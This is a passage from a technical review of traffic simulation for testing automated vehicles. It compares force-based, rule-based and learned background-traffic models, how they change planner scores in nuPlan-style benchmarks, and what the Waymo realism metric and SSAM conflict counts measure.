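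In a visual comparison of the paths in one recording, the simulated cars spread out much like the recorded ones. The recording comes from the same junction that supplied the data for the fit, and Weber and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. A drawing of paths leaves out time, so it looks the same whether two cars pass a point five seconds apart or half a second apart, though only the second case is dangerous. A stronger check would compare post-encroachment times, as in the study of Waymo and Lyft cars at stop signs. Weber and colleagues already calculate these times for the recorded encounters to pick out test scenarios.

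It is also unclear whether forces fitted at one junction would suit another junction or another country. *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models* (2022) examines this question for shared streets and compares an adjusted model with recordings of cars moving through crowds.

### Motorcycles between the lanes in Athens

Anagnostopoulos and Geroliminis chose a different design for Athens. Their cars stay in their lanes under a simple following rule, and only the motorcycles move freely. The model has no accelerations at all. Each motorcycle has a heading and a speed, and its neighbours change the heading:

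$$\vec e_{\text{desired}} \propto \vec e_0 + \sum_j R_j\,\vec n_j, \qquad R_j = k\,e^{-g_j/D}$$

Here $\vec e_0$ is the direction of the road, $\vec n_j$ points sideways away from neighbour $j$, and $g_j$ is the gap the rider expects 0.88 s from now. For vehicles travelling in the same direction, $k$ is 0.1 and $D$ is 3 m, so a motorcyclist who expects to touch a car turns about 6° away from it. The pedestrian model that this one is based on has $k$ = 3 and $D$ = 0.1 m, so a pedestrian reacts only when the expected gap is very small, but then turns by about 70°.

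Each agent's speed is the free distance ahead divided by a time gap of 0.9 s, up to the desired speed, so an agent can never run into the one ahead. In a simulation of 100 m of dense traffic on three lanes, the motorcycles formed stable lanes between the cars within five minutes, and no collision occurred. The distribution of vehicles across the road resembled that in a 15-minute sample of the recordings. Anagnostopoulos and Geroliminis describe this agreement as qualitative. The simulated road had no traffic lights, and no cars changed lanes.

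Anagnostopoulos and Geroliminis prefer this design partly because they warn that inertia can cause local gridlock. In models that compute accelerations, vehicles keep moving until a force has slowed them. A plausible mechanism is that a motorcycle overshoots a gap and gets stuck between two cars because the forces from the cars cancel the force driving it forward. Their study did not include a model with inertia for comparison.

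Other simulations suggest that removing inertia is not enough to prevent gridlock. In *Heterogeneity-induced lane and band formation in self-driven particle systems*, Khelfa, Korbmacher and colleagues (2021) simulated 45 pedestrian-sized agents of two types, all heading the same way, using both the social force model and a model without inertia. When the two types differed in speed or size, they separated into lanes. When each agent instead changed its behaviour according to the type of agent ahead, the types formed bands across the whole width, and all the agents were stuck at the slower speed. Both models produced both patterns. Some studies assume that human drivers keep a longer gap behind automated vehicles, in which case their behaviour would also depend on the type of vehicle ahead. It is an open question whether bands would form among full-size vehicles.

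A model without acceleration also has a drawback in function tests. Suppose a simulated car in the Athens model is travelling at its top speed of 8.85 m/s when the vehicle under test cuts in, leaving a gap of 4.5 m. In the next 0.05 s step, the car's speed drops to 5 m/s, a deceleration of 77 m/s². A reckless cut-in would therefore look harmless, as it would with the IDM without a braking cap.

### Human drivers on a road without lanes

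Force-based models can also specify how automated vehicles should drive. In *Lane-free Artificial-Fluid Concept for Vehicular Traffic*, Papageorgiou, Mountakis and colleagues (2019) point out that a car about 1.8 m wide fills only half of a motorway lane. They propose roads without lanes for connected automated vehicles, with three forces determining each vehicle's acceleration. One force pulls the vehicle towards its desired speed, another pushes it back from vehicles ahead, and a third, the *nudge*, lets vehicles behind push it forwards or sideways. The nudge reverses the usual adaptation of force-based models to vehicles, because it is meant to make vehicles respond to those behind them.

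Syed, Rostami-Shahrbabaki and Bogenberger (2025), in *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?*, simulated a mix of human-driven and automated vehicles on a ring road 1 km long and 10.2 m wide, enough for three ordinary lanes. The automated vehicles followed forces of this kind, and each was also drawn towards a sideways position that matched its desired speed. The human drivers followed a strip-based version of the Gipps model that other researchers had checked against video from a highway in Mumbai.

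| Share of human drivers | Highest flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16,700 |
| 5% | 13,300 |
| 100% | 8,100 |

A few human drivers reduce the flow so much because they do not respond to nudges, and automated vehicles get stuck behind them. Syed and colleagues conclude that about 60% of vehicles must be automated before the main benefits appear. A modified controller, which gathers automated vehicles into corridors between the human drivers, raised the flow by nearly 10% at best.

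Syed and colleagues attribute the large difference between all-human and all-automated traffic to the coordinating forces, but the assumed time gaps could explain all of it. The human drivers react in 1.5 s on average and the automated vehicles in 0.5 s, and in the Gipps model the reaction time is also the time gap. At 23 m/s, with 4 m cars and a standstill gap of 2 m, a single file of human drivers carries about 2,040 vehicles an hour and a single file of automated vehicles about 4,730. That is a ratio of 2.3, compared with 2.1 in the simulation. The forces may still help by letting cars with different desired speeds pass one another. To measure their contribution, a study would have to give both groups the same time gap.

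The results also depend on tuning. Stronger forces raised the flow with only automated vehicles from 16,700 to 18,000, and removing the standstill gap raised it to almost 20,000. When Syed and colleagues made human drivers more willing to move sideways for a small gain in speed, the flow with only human drivers fell from 8,100 to 7,400.

Syed and colleagues also found a safety problem in the force model. If a slower vehicle ahead pushes a car back as strongly as a faster one behind nudges it forward, the forces cancel and the car keeps its speed until it hits the vehicle ahead. This happened especially in dense traffic, and adjusting the weights did not reliably prevent it. They therefore also calculated a safe speed from the Gipps model and capped each car's acceleration at what that speed allowed. Kanagaraj and Treiber avoid the problem by leaving the vehicles behind out of the braking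 rule.

### Whether a force-based background changes a test result

No published study appears to have checked whether an automated driving function that passes its tests among lane-based vehicles fails them among force-based ones, or the reverse. Weber and colleagues came closest, because they built their model for such tests, but had not yet put an automated vehicle into the simulation. The other studies measure flow, travel times or the positions of vehicles on the road.

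A force-based model could make a test harder or easier to pass. Motorcycles between lanes and cars that cut corners create situations that fixed paths exclude, and a function might fail in them. But the vehicle under test also repels every agent around it. If it forces its way into a junction, the others move aside, perhaps more readily than real drivers would, so the function could pass when it should not.

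A suitable experiment would run the same driving function through the same junction, with the same vehicle arrivals, against three kinds of background traffic. The first would use fixed paths and an ordinary car-following rule, the second would use a force-based model, and the third would take its speeds from the force-based model but keep the fixed paths. The third would separate the effect of sideways movement from the effect of different braking. Researchers would have to fit all three to the same recordings until flows and average speeds matched, because a difference in density could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

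They would then count collisions and short post-encroachment times, and list the situations in which the function passes with one background and fails with another. They would need many runs, because 20 failures against 30 in 1,000 runs per background could easily be chance, whereas 200 against 300 in 10,000 runs could not. Even if the verdicts differed, the researchers would not know which background was right. To find out, they would need recordings from a junction they had not used for fitting, to see which model reproduces how closely, and in what order, real drivers pass one another.

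## Whether the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle under test

Even a simulated driver that follows, misjudges and steers like a person can spoil a function test if it ignores the vehicle under test. The background traffic can repeat its recorded paths (log replay), follow a written rule, or be controlled by a neural network trained on recordings. Recent experiments have measured how much this choice changes a planner's score.

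### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, describes log replay as a near-perfect recreation of the recording. However, it adds that the simulation quickly diverges from the recording once the planner acts differently from the recorded driver.

*Rule-based agents* in nuPlan start at their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the IDM along the centre line of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded paths, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour too uncooperative to model easily. A cyclist therefore never responds when the vehicle under test passes too closely, even in nuPlan's reactive mode.

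*Learned agents* can change lanes and respond to vehicles beside them, but nobody wrote down what they will do in a given situation.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that log replay heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because replayed vehicles never deviate from their route. They also argue that IDM agents are too accommodating. Researchers still use both. *CarPLAN* (2026), for example, evaluates a new planner against replayed traffic and IDM agents.

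### One lane change in each kind of traffic

Suppose a recorded driver stayed behind a slow van while a car in the next lane drove past at a steady 15 m/s. In the test, the planner instead changes lanes and ends up 6 m ahead of that car at 13 m/s. The driver behind could avoid a collision by braking at only 2²/(2 × 6) = 0.33 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice.

In log replay, the car behind continues at 15 m/s and hits the vehicle under test after 3 s. Some benchmarks therefore count only collisions that the vehicle under test caused. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that one type of driving agent collided in 2.0% of cases in replayed traffic but was at fault in only 0.7%. However, excusing rear-end collisions may also excuse a planner that cuts in recklessly.

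An IDM agent does not react to the vehicle under test until that vehicle becomes its leader, which happens here at a gap of 6 m. With the example parameters used earlier, the formula then gives a deceleration of 36.6 m/s². With braking capped at 8 m/s², the agent brakes at the limit for about a third of a second, drops below 13 m/s and lets the gap open again. It would also avoid a collision if the planner had left only 2 m, so the test would reveal little about whether the planner chooses sensible gaps.

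A learned agent can respond while the vehicle under test is still drifting towards the lane marking, because its network receives the positions of all nearby vehicles. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network gives a 60% probability to slowing down, 30% to keeping the same speed and 10% to speeding up to close the gap. The test vehicle's planner then sometimes has to abandon the lane change, as it would on a real road. A real network could get these probabilities badly wrong.

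### How a next-token model drives

SMART, the learned model that Bosch researchers later put into nuPlan, predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts recorded movements into pieces of 0.5 s and groups similar pieces into a fixed vocabulary of short movements called *tokens*. At 15 m/s, one token might be "7.5 m straight ahead" and another "7.25 m straight ahead", the distance covered when braking at 2 m/s². It also divides the road map into pieces of at most 5 m and turns these into tokens.

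The network predicts an agent's next movement from the agent's previous tokens, the nearby road, and the movements of other agents within 50 m. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The simulation picks a token for each agent, moves all of them, and repeats the process from the new positions. The agents react to the vehicle under test because its movements are among the inputs to the next prediction.

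If half of recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts a single position averages the two and produces a path straight into the obstacle. Choosing from a list avoids this because the model can assign a 50% probability to each side.

In training, the network tries to give a high probability to the token that the real driver "chose". Its error for one agent is

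$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t}\log p\left(a_{t+1}\mid \text{past tokens, road, neighbours}\right)$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the token that matches the recorded movement. A probability of 0.9 for the right token adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.

Small errors can build up when the network drives on its own, because each prediction starts from the position the previous one produced. Wu and colleagues therefore add noise during training by sometimes replacing the best-matching token with a similar one, so that the next token starts from a slightly wrong position. This teaches the network to recover from its own small deviations, but gives it much less practice with a neighbour that takes a completely different route from the recorded one.

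### Replaying until the vehicle departs from the recording

An engineer can also combine replay with reactive agents. Weber and colleagues call their version *adaptive replay-to-sim*. The vehicle under test takes the place of one recorded vehicle, and the others initially follow their recorded paths. If the vehicle under test departs from the path of the vehicle it replaced by more than a threshold, agent models start controlling the surrounding vehicles.

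In the lane-change example, with a threshold of 1 m and a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the switch would happen one second into the manoeuvre, early enough for the car behind to respond. With a threshold of 3 m, the car behind would continue at 15 m/s until the vehicle under test was almost in the middle of its lane. A very small threshold would hand over to the models after even a harmless difference in position, which wastes the recording.

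The approach keeps real behaviour for as long as it is valid. Drone recordings also show where each driver was heading, which helps to calibrate the agents. Engineers can go back to a moment before the switch and repeat the scene with, for example, more aggressive drivers. However, the result depends on the agent models from the switch onward, which is when the test becomes interesting. Weber and colleagues had not yet run the approach with an automated driving system.

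### Thirteen planners among SMART agents

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, a study led by Bosch, replaced nuPlan's IDM agents with SMART agents and left the rest of the benchmark unchanged. They trained a seven-million-parameter version of SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. Every 0.5 s, the model receives the current scene and the previous second of history, and the simulation moves each agent according to its most probable token.

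Taking the most probable token makes the results repeatable, but it also removes variety. In the lane-change example, the driver behind would ease off every time, instead of keeping going or speeding up in 40% of cases. SMART agents used this way may therefore still be more cooperative than the drivers in their training recordings.

Hagedorn and colleagues ran 14 planners, one of which is the recorded human drive, on a standard set of 1,090 scenarios and a hard set of 280. Each scenario lasts 15 s. The hard set contains scenarios in which PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, had its worst scores.

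nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 100. Time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5 in it, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2. A planner that does everything else perfectly but lets the time to collision fall below the limit scores 11/16, or 69. A slightly different movement by a background car can thus cost 31 points in one scenario.

| Planner | Type | Standard set, log replay | Standard set, IDM → SMART | Hard set, IDM → SMART |
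|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drive | recording | 94 | 80 → 76 | 69 → 64 |
| IDM planner | rules | 76 | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | hybrid | 93 | 93 → 89 | 76 → 72 |
| GameFormer | hybrid | 81 | 82 → 78 | 70 → 62 |
| DTPP | hybrid | 64 | 64 → 62 | 47 → 47 |
| PLUTO | hybrid | 93 | 87 → 84 | 76 → 69 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 53 | 51 → 43 | 41 → 38 |
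| GC-PGP | imitation | 59 | 56 → 50 | 43 → 41 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 73 | 70 → 65 | 58 → 51 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 85 | 77 → 72 | 59 → 58 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 50 | 55 → 53 | 37 → 38 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 |

Imitation planners learn to copy recorded drivers, and hybrid planners combine a learned part with hand-written rules. CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation.

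On the standard set, imitation planners lost an average of 5.2 points, hybrids 3.3 and rule-based planners 2.0. On the hard set, they lost 2.8, 4.8 and 4.5 points respectively. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rules keep a planner's performance steady in simple situations but work less well in merges and turns that require negotiation.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the averages suggest, because the rule-based group includes only two planners. The increase in the group's average loss comes entirely from the simple IDM planner, which lost nothing on the standard set and 7 points on the hard one. PDM-Closed lost less on the hard set (2 points) than on the standard set (4 points).

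Changing the agents also left the order of the planners nearly intact. On the standard set, CaRL moved from a three-way tie to first place, and GC-PGP and PDM-Open swapped places near the bottom. On the hard set, two pairs in the middle swapped. Testing with IDM agents would therefore have led to much the same choice of best planner, but it made the absolute scores too high, which matters more when deciding whether a planner is good enough.

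Switching the surrounding traffic from log replay to IDM agents often changes a planner's score more than switching from IDM to SMART agents. PlanTF's score drops from 85 with log replay to 77 with IDM and 72 with SMART. The log-replay scores come from earlier publications, so this comparison is slightly less reliable.

### Where the points go

Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the caution of IDM agents, which leave large gaps and yield early. When driving among SMART agents, all seven planners without written rules did worse on time to collision, and 11 of the 13 planners made less progress.

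In lane-change scenes, 10 of the 13 planners improved, including the IDM planner, which gained 9 points. This is probably because SMART agents respond to a vehicle in the next lane.

Some of the largest losses occurred in scenes with almost no negotiation. Of the 13 planners, 11 did worse when following another car in the same lane, where PlanTF lost 35 points, and 12 did worse when stationary in traffic. Better reactions from vehicles in neighbouring lanes cannot explain this. SMART vehicles may stop and start irregularly, as people do, and so expose real weaknesses in the planners. They may also move oddly because the network makes mistakes. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing the simulated leaders' speeds with the recorded speeds in the same scenes could.

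Hagedorn and colleagues offer some evidence that SMART is more realistic than the IDM. Over 8 s, SMART agents were on average 0.75 m from the recorded positions, compared with 9.6 m for IDM agents. SMART also scored 0.76 on Waymo's realism metric, compared with 0.62 for the IDM. However, the 0.76 is for the published version of SMART on Waymo's data, not the version that Hagedorn and colleagues trained for nuPlan.

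### Lane changes in denser traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues then used 30 scenarios from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles to recorded scenes. In each one, the planner has to change lanes to stay on its route. The table gives scores with IDM agents and then with SMART agents:

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
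| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| Average of all 13 planners | 45 → 45 | 44 → 38 | 49 → 26 |

With IDM agents, the average score is no lower in dense traffic than in light traffic, even though changing into a crowded lane should be harder. With SMART agents, the average falls from 45 to 26. This is the clearest sign in the study that tests with IDM traffic miss some of the difficulty of dense traffic.

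In dense traffic a safe lane change is often impossible. Hagedorn and colleagues report that rule-based and hybrid planners then tend to stay in their lane and keep part of their score, while learned planners fail abruptly. PDM-Closed fits this description, but DTPP, a hybrid, lost 49 points. CaRL, the best planner on both larger sets, lost 37. It was trained against IDM agents, and Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training it against SMART agents instead.

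Each density has only ten scenarios, so one scenario can shift a planner's score by up to 10 points. The Diffusion Planner loses 19 points at low density and gains 19 at medium density, which looks more like chance than a property of the planner. The average over all the planners is more reliable, though they all faced the same ten scenarios.

### nuPlan-R and the opposite result

One month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also replaced nuPlan's IDM agents with learned ones. It used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until plausible paths remain. Each future position of each agent has its own noise level, so the model can replace an uncertain prediction with the actual position as soon as the vehicle under test has moved.

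Only some of the agents react. At each step, Peng and colleagues calculate how strongly each agent $i$ interacts with the vehicle under test:

$$I_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_0} + w_v\,\frac{|v_i|}{\max |v|} + w_h\left(1-|\cos\Delta\theta_i|\right)$$

$d_i$ is agent $i$'s distance to the vehicle under test, $v_i$ is their relative speed and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the difference in their headings. $d_0$ is a reference distance and the $w$ terms are weights. The agents with the highest values react, and the others replay their recorded paths.

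In the lane-change example, the car behind scores well on distance, but its last term is zero because it heads in the same direction as the vehicle under test. If an oncoming car approaches at a relative speed of 28 m/s, the speed term for the car behind is only 2/28, or 7% of the maximum. Whether the car behind reacts depends on the weights and on how many agents are allowed to react.

The results on the hard set differ sharply from those of Hagedorn and colleagues:

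| Planner | Peng and colleagues: IDM → diffusion agents | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human drive | 69 → 86 | 69 → 64 |
| PlanTF | 60 → 73 | 59 → 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 → 76 | 68 → 63 |
| GC-PGP | 43 → 46 | 43 → 41 |
| IDM planner | 62 → 57 | 62 → 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 75 → 67 | 76 → 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 → 67 | 76 → 72 |

With IDM agents the two studies agree to within about a point, so the difference between their results almost certainly comes from the learned agents. PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner beat PDM-Closed by 6 and 8 points in traffic simulated with diffusion agents, but trail it by 16 and 11 points with SMART agents. Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark shows the strengths of learned planners more fairly, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues still find rule-based and hybrid planners ahead of those trained purely by imitation.

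### Why the two studies may disagree

Neither study tested why, but the most likely reason is that traffic in nuPlan-R stays closer to the recording. The human drive is the best clue. It repeats the recorded path whatever the other vehicles do, so it fits the traffic perfectly if they also repeat their paths and fits worse the more they deviate. Its score rose by 17 points among the diffusion agents and fell by 5 among SMART agents.

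Log replay would benefit planners that imitate recorded drivers, because it tests them in situations much like those they learned from. On the standard set, PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner score 8 and 7 points higher in log replay than among IDM agents, while PDM-Closed scores 93 in both. PDM-Closed may lose points in log replay on the hard set because scenes there more often require another driver to give way, which replayed vehicles, unlike IDM agents, do not do.

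nuPlan-R would stay close to the recording partly because it replays the less relevant agents. The diffusion model also receives a goal for each agent, and if those goals come from the recording, they would pull even the reactive agents back towards their recorded paths. On several measures, Peng and colleagues' agents are nearly indistinguishable from log replay. They leave the road 4.8% of the time, against 4.4% in log replay, and collide with the vehicle under test in 1.45% of cases, against 1.53%.

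Very realistic agents would produce the same numbers, because real traffic would also do what it did in the recording if the vehicle under test drove exactly as the recorded driver had. Testing with the human drive therefore cannot show whether a model is realistic or merely repeats the recording. A quick check would be to run PlanTF and PDM-Closed on the hard set in pure log replay. If they score about 73 and 67, the reactions in nuPlan-R contribute very little to its results.

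Another possible reason is that PlanTF and the diffusion agents were both trained on nuPlan recordings, so the agents may behave like the traffic PlanTF learned from. This can be only part of the explanation, because Hagedorn and colleagues also trained SMART on nuPlan recordings, and PlanTF did no better with SMART agents.

*AutoWorld* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the diffusion agents react well. It compares a new traffic model with Nexus, the design that Peng and colleagues followed, while a separate planner drives the vehicle under test. Nexus agents collided with that vehicle at a rate of 35% with a rule-based planner and 38% with a learned one, compared with 10% and 13% for the new model. Peng and colleagues report only 1.75% for Nexus, so the two studies must measure collisions very differently, and the comparison within *AutoWorld* is more informative than the rates themselves.

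*Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner with replayed vehicles, IDM agents and learned SMART agents. Adding a second learned model would be useful, because two such models can disagree considerably.

### What the Waymo realism score measures

Researchers usually justify a learned traffic model by citing its realism score, most often from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023. For each scene, entrants receive 1.1 s of recorded traffic and produce 32 simulations of the next 8 s, with up to 128 road users.

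The organisers, Montali and colleagues, do not compare paths directly, because a driver who could have turned left or right has more than one realistic future. They check instead how probable the recorded behaviour is according to the 32 simulations. For each road user they compute nine quantities:

- four of its own movement: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- three about others: distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether it collides
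- two about the road: distance to the edge and whether it leaves the road

They sort the simulated values of each quantity into a histogram and look up the recorded value at each time step. If $p_t$ is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at step $t$, the result for that quantity is

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If $p_t$ is 0.8 for half the steps and 0.2 for the rest, $m$ is 0.4. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

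On the 2023 benchmark, a perfect copy of the recording scores only 0.722, because each histogram combines all 8 s and a car that accelerates from 5 to 10 m/s fills several bins rather than one. The best entry in that year's competition scored 0.645, and agents that continued at constant speed scored 0.287. Scores from different years are not comparable. The small version of SMART scored 0.66 on the 2023 benchmark and 0.76 on the 2024 one, which is higher than the score of a perfect copy in 2023.

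The score rewards variety among simulated futures. In one comparison by Montali and colleagues, the same model scored 11% higher with 32 different futures than with one future repeated 32 times. SMART's score therefore does not fully apply to the agents in the study by Hagedorn and colleagues, which always take the most probable token.

A larger limitation is that entrants also control the vehicle that stands in for the automated car. They have to use a separate model for it, but they supply that model themselves and have no reason to make it behave in ways the other agents don't anticipate. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing future entries with planners that the entrants do not control.

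### Reactions to a vehicle that leaves the recording

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *ReactSim-Bench*. They needed vehicles that deviate from the recording in plausible ways, so they ran the Diffusion Planner 16 times in each of many nuPlan scenes, without giving it the route and with extra randomness. They filtered the resulting paths by rules and then checked them by hand. This left 2,636 scenarios in which the vehicle under test differs from the recording in direction (799), lateral position (900) or speed (937).

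The paths force the other vehicles to react. If the background traffic only replays the recording, the vehicle under test collides in 83% of the scenarios, and the time to collision falls below 0.5 s in 98%.

Zhang and colleagues tested six learned models in two ways. In the realism test, the model controls all the vehicles, as in the Waymo competition. In the reaction test, the vehicle under test follows its new path, and the model controls only the others. The table shows the average number of agents per scenario that cause a collision with the vehicle under test:

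| Model | Average distance from the recording (m) | Collisions, realism test | Collisions, reaction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | n/a | n/a | 0.983 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All the learned models react to some extent, since they cause far fewer collisions than log replay. But collisions with SMART agents are 11 times as frequent in the reaction test as in the realism test. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model which controls every vehicle can coordinate them because its prediction for the automated car always comes true, whereas an independent planner may not drive the car as the model predicts.

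The 11-fold increase is an upper estimate of how much SMART's reactions worsen, because part of it comes from the test itself. Zhang and colleagues chose the new paths because they lead to conflicts, so the reaction test is harder even for a model that reacts perfectly. The vehicle under test also follows its path whatever happens, as a replayed vehicle does, whereas a real planner would often brake too.

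MTR and CTG provide better evidence that realism and reaction are different abilities. MTR strays an average of 2.55 m from the recordings, compared with 1.94 m for CTG, yet it causes less than a quarter as many collisions in the reaction test. Zhang and colleagues also point to CATK, a refined version of SMART that is more realistic but reacts slightly worse. The difference in reaction is about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios, so the two models are effectively tied on that test.

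One scenario shows how a realistic model can fail. The vehicle under test joins a main road from a ramp earlier than in the recording, so the car behind has to make room. When the CTG model controls that car, it continues almost as recorded and hits the vehicle. The CATK car slows down, but not enough. Only the TrajTok car brakes in time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models still tend to follow the recorded paths. Training on recordings is a plausible reason, because the other drivers' recorded responses always fit what the automated car really did. A network can learn what usually happens next in such a scene without learning how it depends on that car.

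Updating a model's predictions more than once per second generally improved its reactions in ReactSim-Bench, because the model gets newer information about the vehicle under test. In the Waymo competition, frequent updates often lower the realism score, because errors build up with every new prediction. Montali and colleagues found that the same model scored 0.575 with two updates per second and 0.338 with ten. A team that tunes its model for this score may therefore choose an update rate that makes the model slower to react.

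ReactSim-Bench measures whether agents react safely, not whether they react as humans would. Agents that braked hard for everything would cause few collisions and be as accommodating as IDM agents. Zhang and colleagues did not include IDM agents, so their results do not show whether learned agents avoid collisions better than rule-based ones.

Researchers now run similar tests on simulators that generate video instead of positions on a map. *ReactDrive* (2026) changes the path of the automated car and checks whether the generated traffic responds plausibly, partly by asking people which video they prefer. Viewers can recognise a car that drives through another one, but they probably can't tell when a car yields slightly too readily.

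Agents may learn to react better if they practise in situations that no recording contains. Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents by *self-play*, in which every vehicle in the simulation runs the same network and learns by trial and error. They added 30 minutes of human driving to keep the agents from developing habits that people would not understand. The agents gained about 63 years of simulated experience. In replayed traffic they caused a collision in 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.6% for a version of SMART trained on 52 days of recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues tested them as the vehicle under test, so it remains open whether they would also make better background traffic for another planner.

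## Collisions and human error in simulated traffic

Most collisions in the tests above were caused by faults in the simulation. On real roads, collisions usually involve a person who looks away, misjudges a gap or falls asleep. The rules that control simulated human drivers leave out most of these lapses, so it is hard to use them to estimate how many crashes automated vehicles would prevent.

### Why simulated drivers seldom crash

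The safe-speed condition in the Gipps and Krauss models prevents collisions if the cars start with safe gaps. The IDM also prevents them, because its braking term grows without limit as the gap closes. With the example parameters, a driver half a metre behind another car, both travelling at 5 m/s, brakes at about 360 m/s², some 36 times what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

Prohibiting collisions makes sense in a traffic study because a pile-up would block the simulated road and spoil the run. The University of Minnesota's *Enhanced Micro-Simulation Models for Accurate Safety Assessment* calls this prohibition deliberate.

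*Investigation of representation of accidents in car-following models* demonstrates that crashes remain possible with the IDM in special cases. If a modeller caps braking at 8 m/s² and a car pulls in 5 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the follower hits it, because avoiding a crash would require braking at 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m/s². But a lane-change rule such as MOBIL prevents agents from pulling in like that, so the case rarely arises.

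Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, measured how the choice of simulated human drivers affects a vehicle's test results. The vehicle under test used the IDM car-following model and the MOBIL lane-changing model. They ran it 5 million times over 400 m of simulated motorway, a total of about 1.2 million miles. It crashed 276 times among drivers whose actions came from recorded frequencies but never among SUMO's drivers, so a test in SUMO alone would have missed these crashes.

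Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, in *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Motorways* (2019), cite a finding that human error contributes to 94% of crashes, and other researchers have inferred that automated vehicles could prevent about 90% of crashes. A simulation can test this common argument for automation only if its human drivers make errors. If those drivers never crash, automated vehicles cannot crash less often.

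### Counting conflicts instead

Researchers therefore count conflicts. Tafidis and Pirdavani (2023) describe simulation combined with surrogate measures like this as the most common way to quantify the effects of automated vehicles. The usual tool is the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a US Federal Highway Administration program that reads the paths of all simulated vehicles. At each time step, it projects every vehicle forward at its current speed for up to 1.5 s. If two vehicles would overlap within that time, their time to collision (TTC) is below the 1.5 s threshold.

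SSAM also requires a post-encroachment time of at most 5 s. When one car follows another, this time is the headway. Nearly every vehicle in busy traffic has a headway below 5 s, so the TTC threshold almost alone determines which rear-end interactions count as conflicts.

Papadoulis and colleagues used SSAM on a Vissim model of the M1 motorway in England, between junctions 19 and 21. Their automated vehicles kept a time gap of 0.6 s behind one another and changed lanes to join other automated vehicles, forming long platoons. The human drivers followed the Wiedemann rule. Papadoulis and colleagues adjusted it to traffic counts and to the TTC values from 156 minutes of driving in a radar-equipped car. They then ran the model 15 times for each weekday and each penetration rate:

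| Penetration rate | Fewer conflicts than with human drivers only |
|---|---|
| 25% | 12–47% |
| 50% | 51–80% |
| 75% | 82–92% |
| 100% | 90–94% |

Papadoulis and colleagues warn against reading the last row as confirmation of the 90% estimate, because a drop in conflicts need not mean an equal drop in crashes. The estimate also assumes that automation removes lapses such as drowsiness and distraction. Drivers simulated with Wiedemann's rule are imprecise but never drowsy or distracted, so removing those lapses cannot explain the drop in conflicts.

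Lower and more uniform speeds could explain much of the drop, because vehicles travelling at the same speed rarely close in on one another, whether or not they are automated. With only automated vehicles, the average journey took about 874 s on every weekday, up from 727 s on Mondays and 822 s on Fridays, because long platoons formed behind slow leaders. If the 44 km of simulated road divides equally between the two directions, the average Monday speed fell from about 110 to 91 km/h.

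The count also included some crashes, with a time to collision of zero. Papadoulis and colleagues traced some of these to cars that changed lanes just as another car appeared at the edge of the simulated road. They prevented these crashes by banning lane changes in the first 50 m. Some researchers delete such events as software errors, while others keep them.

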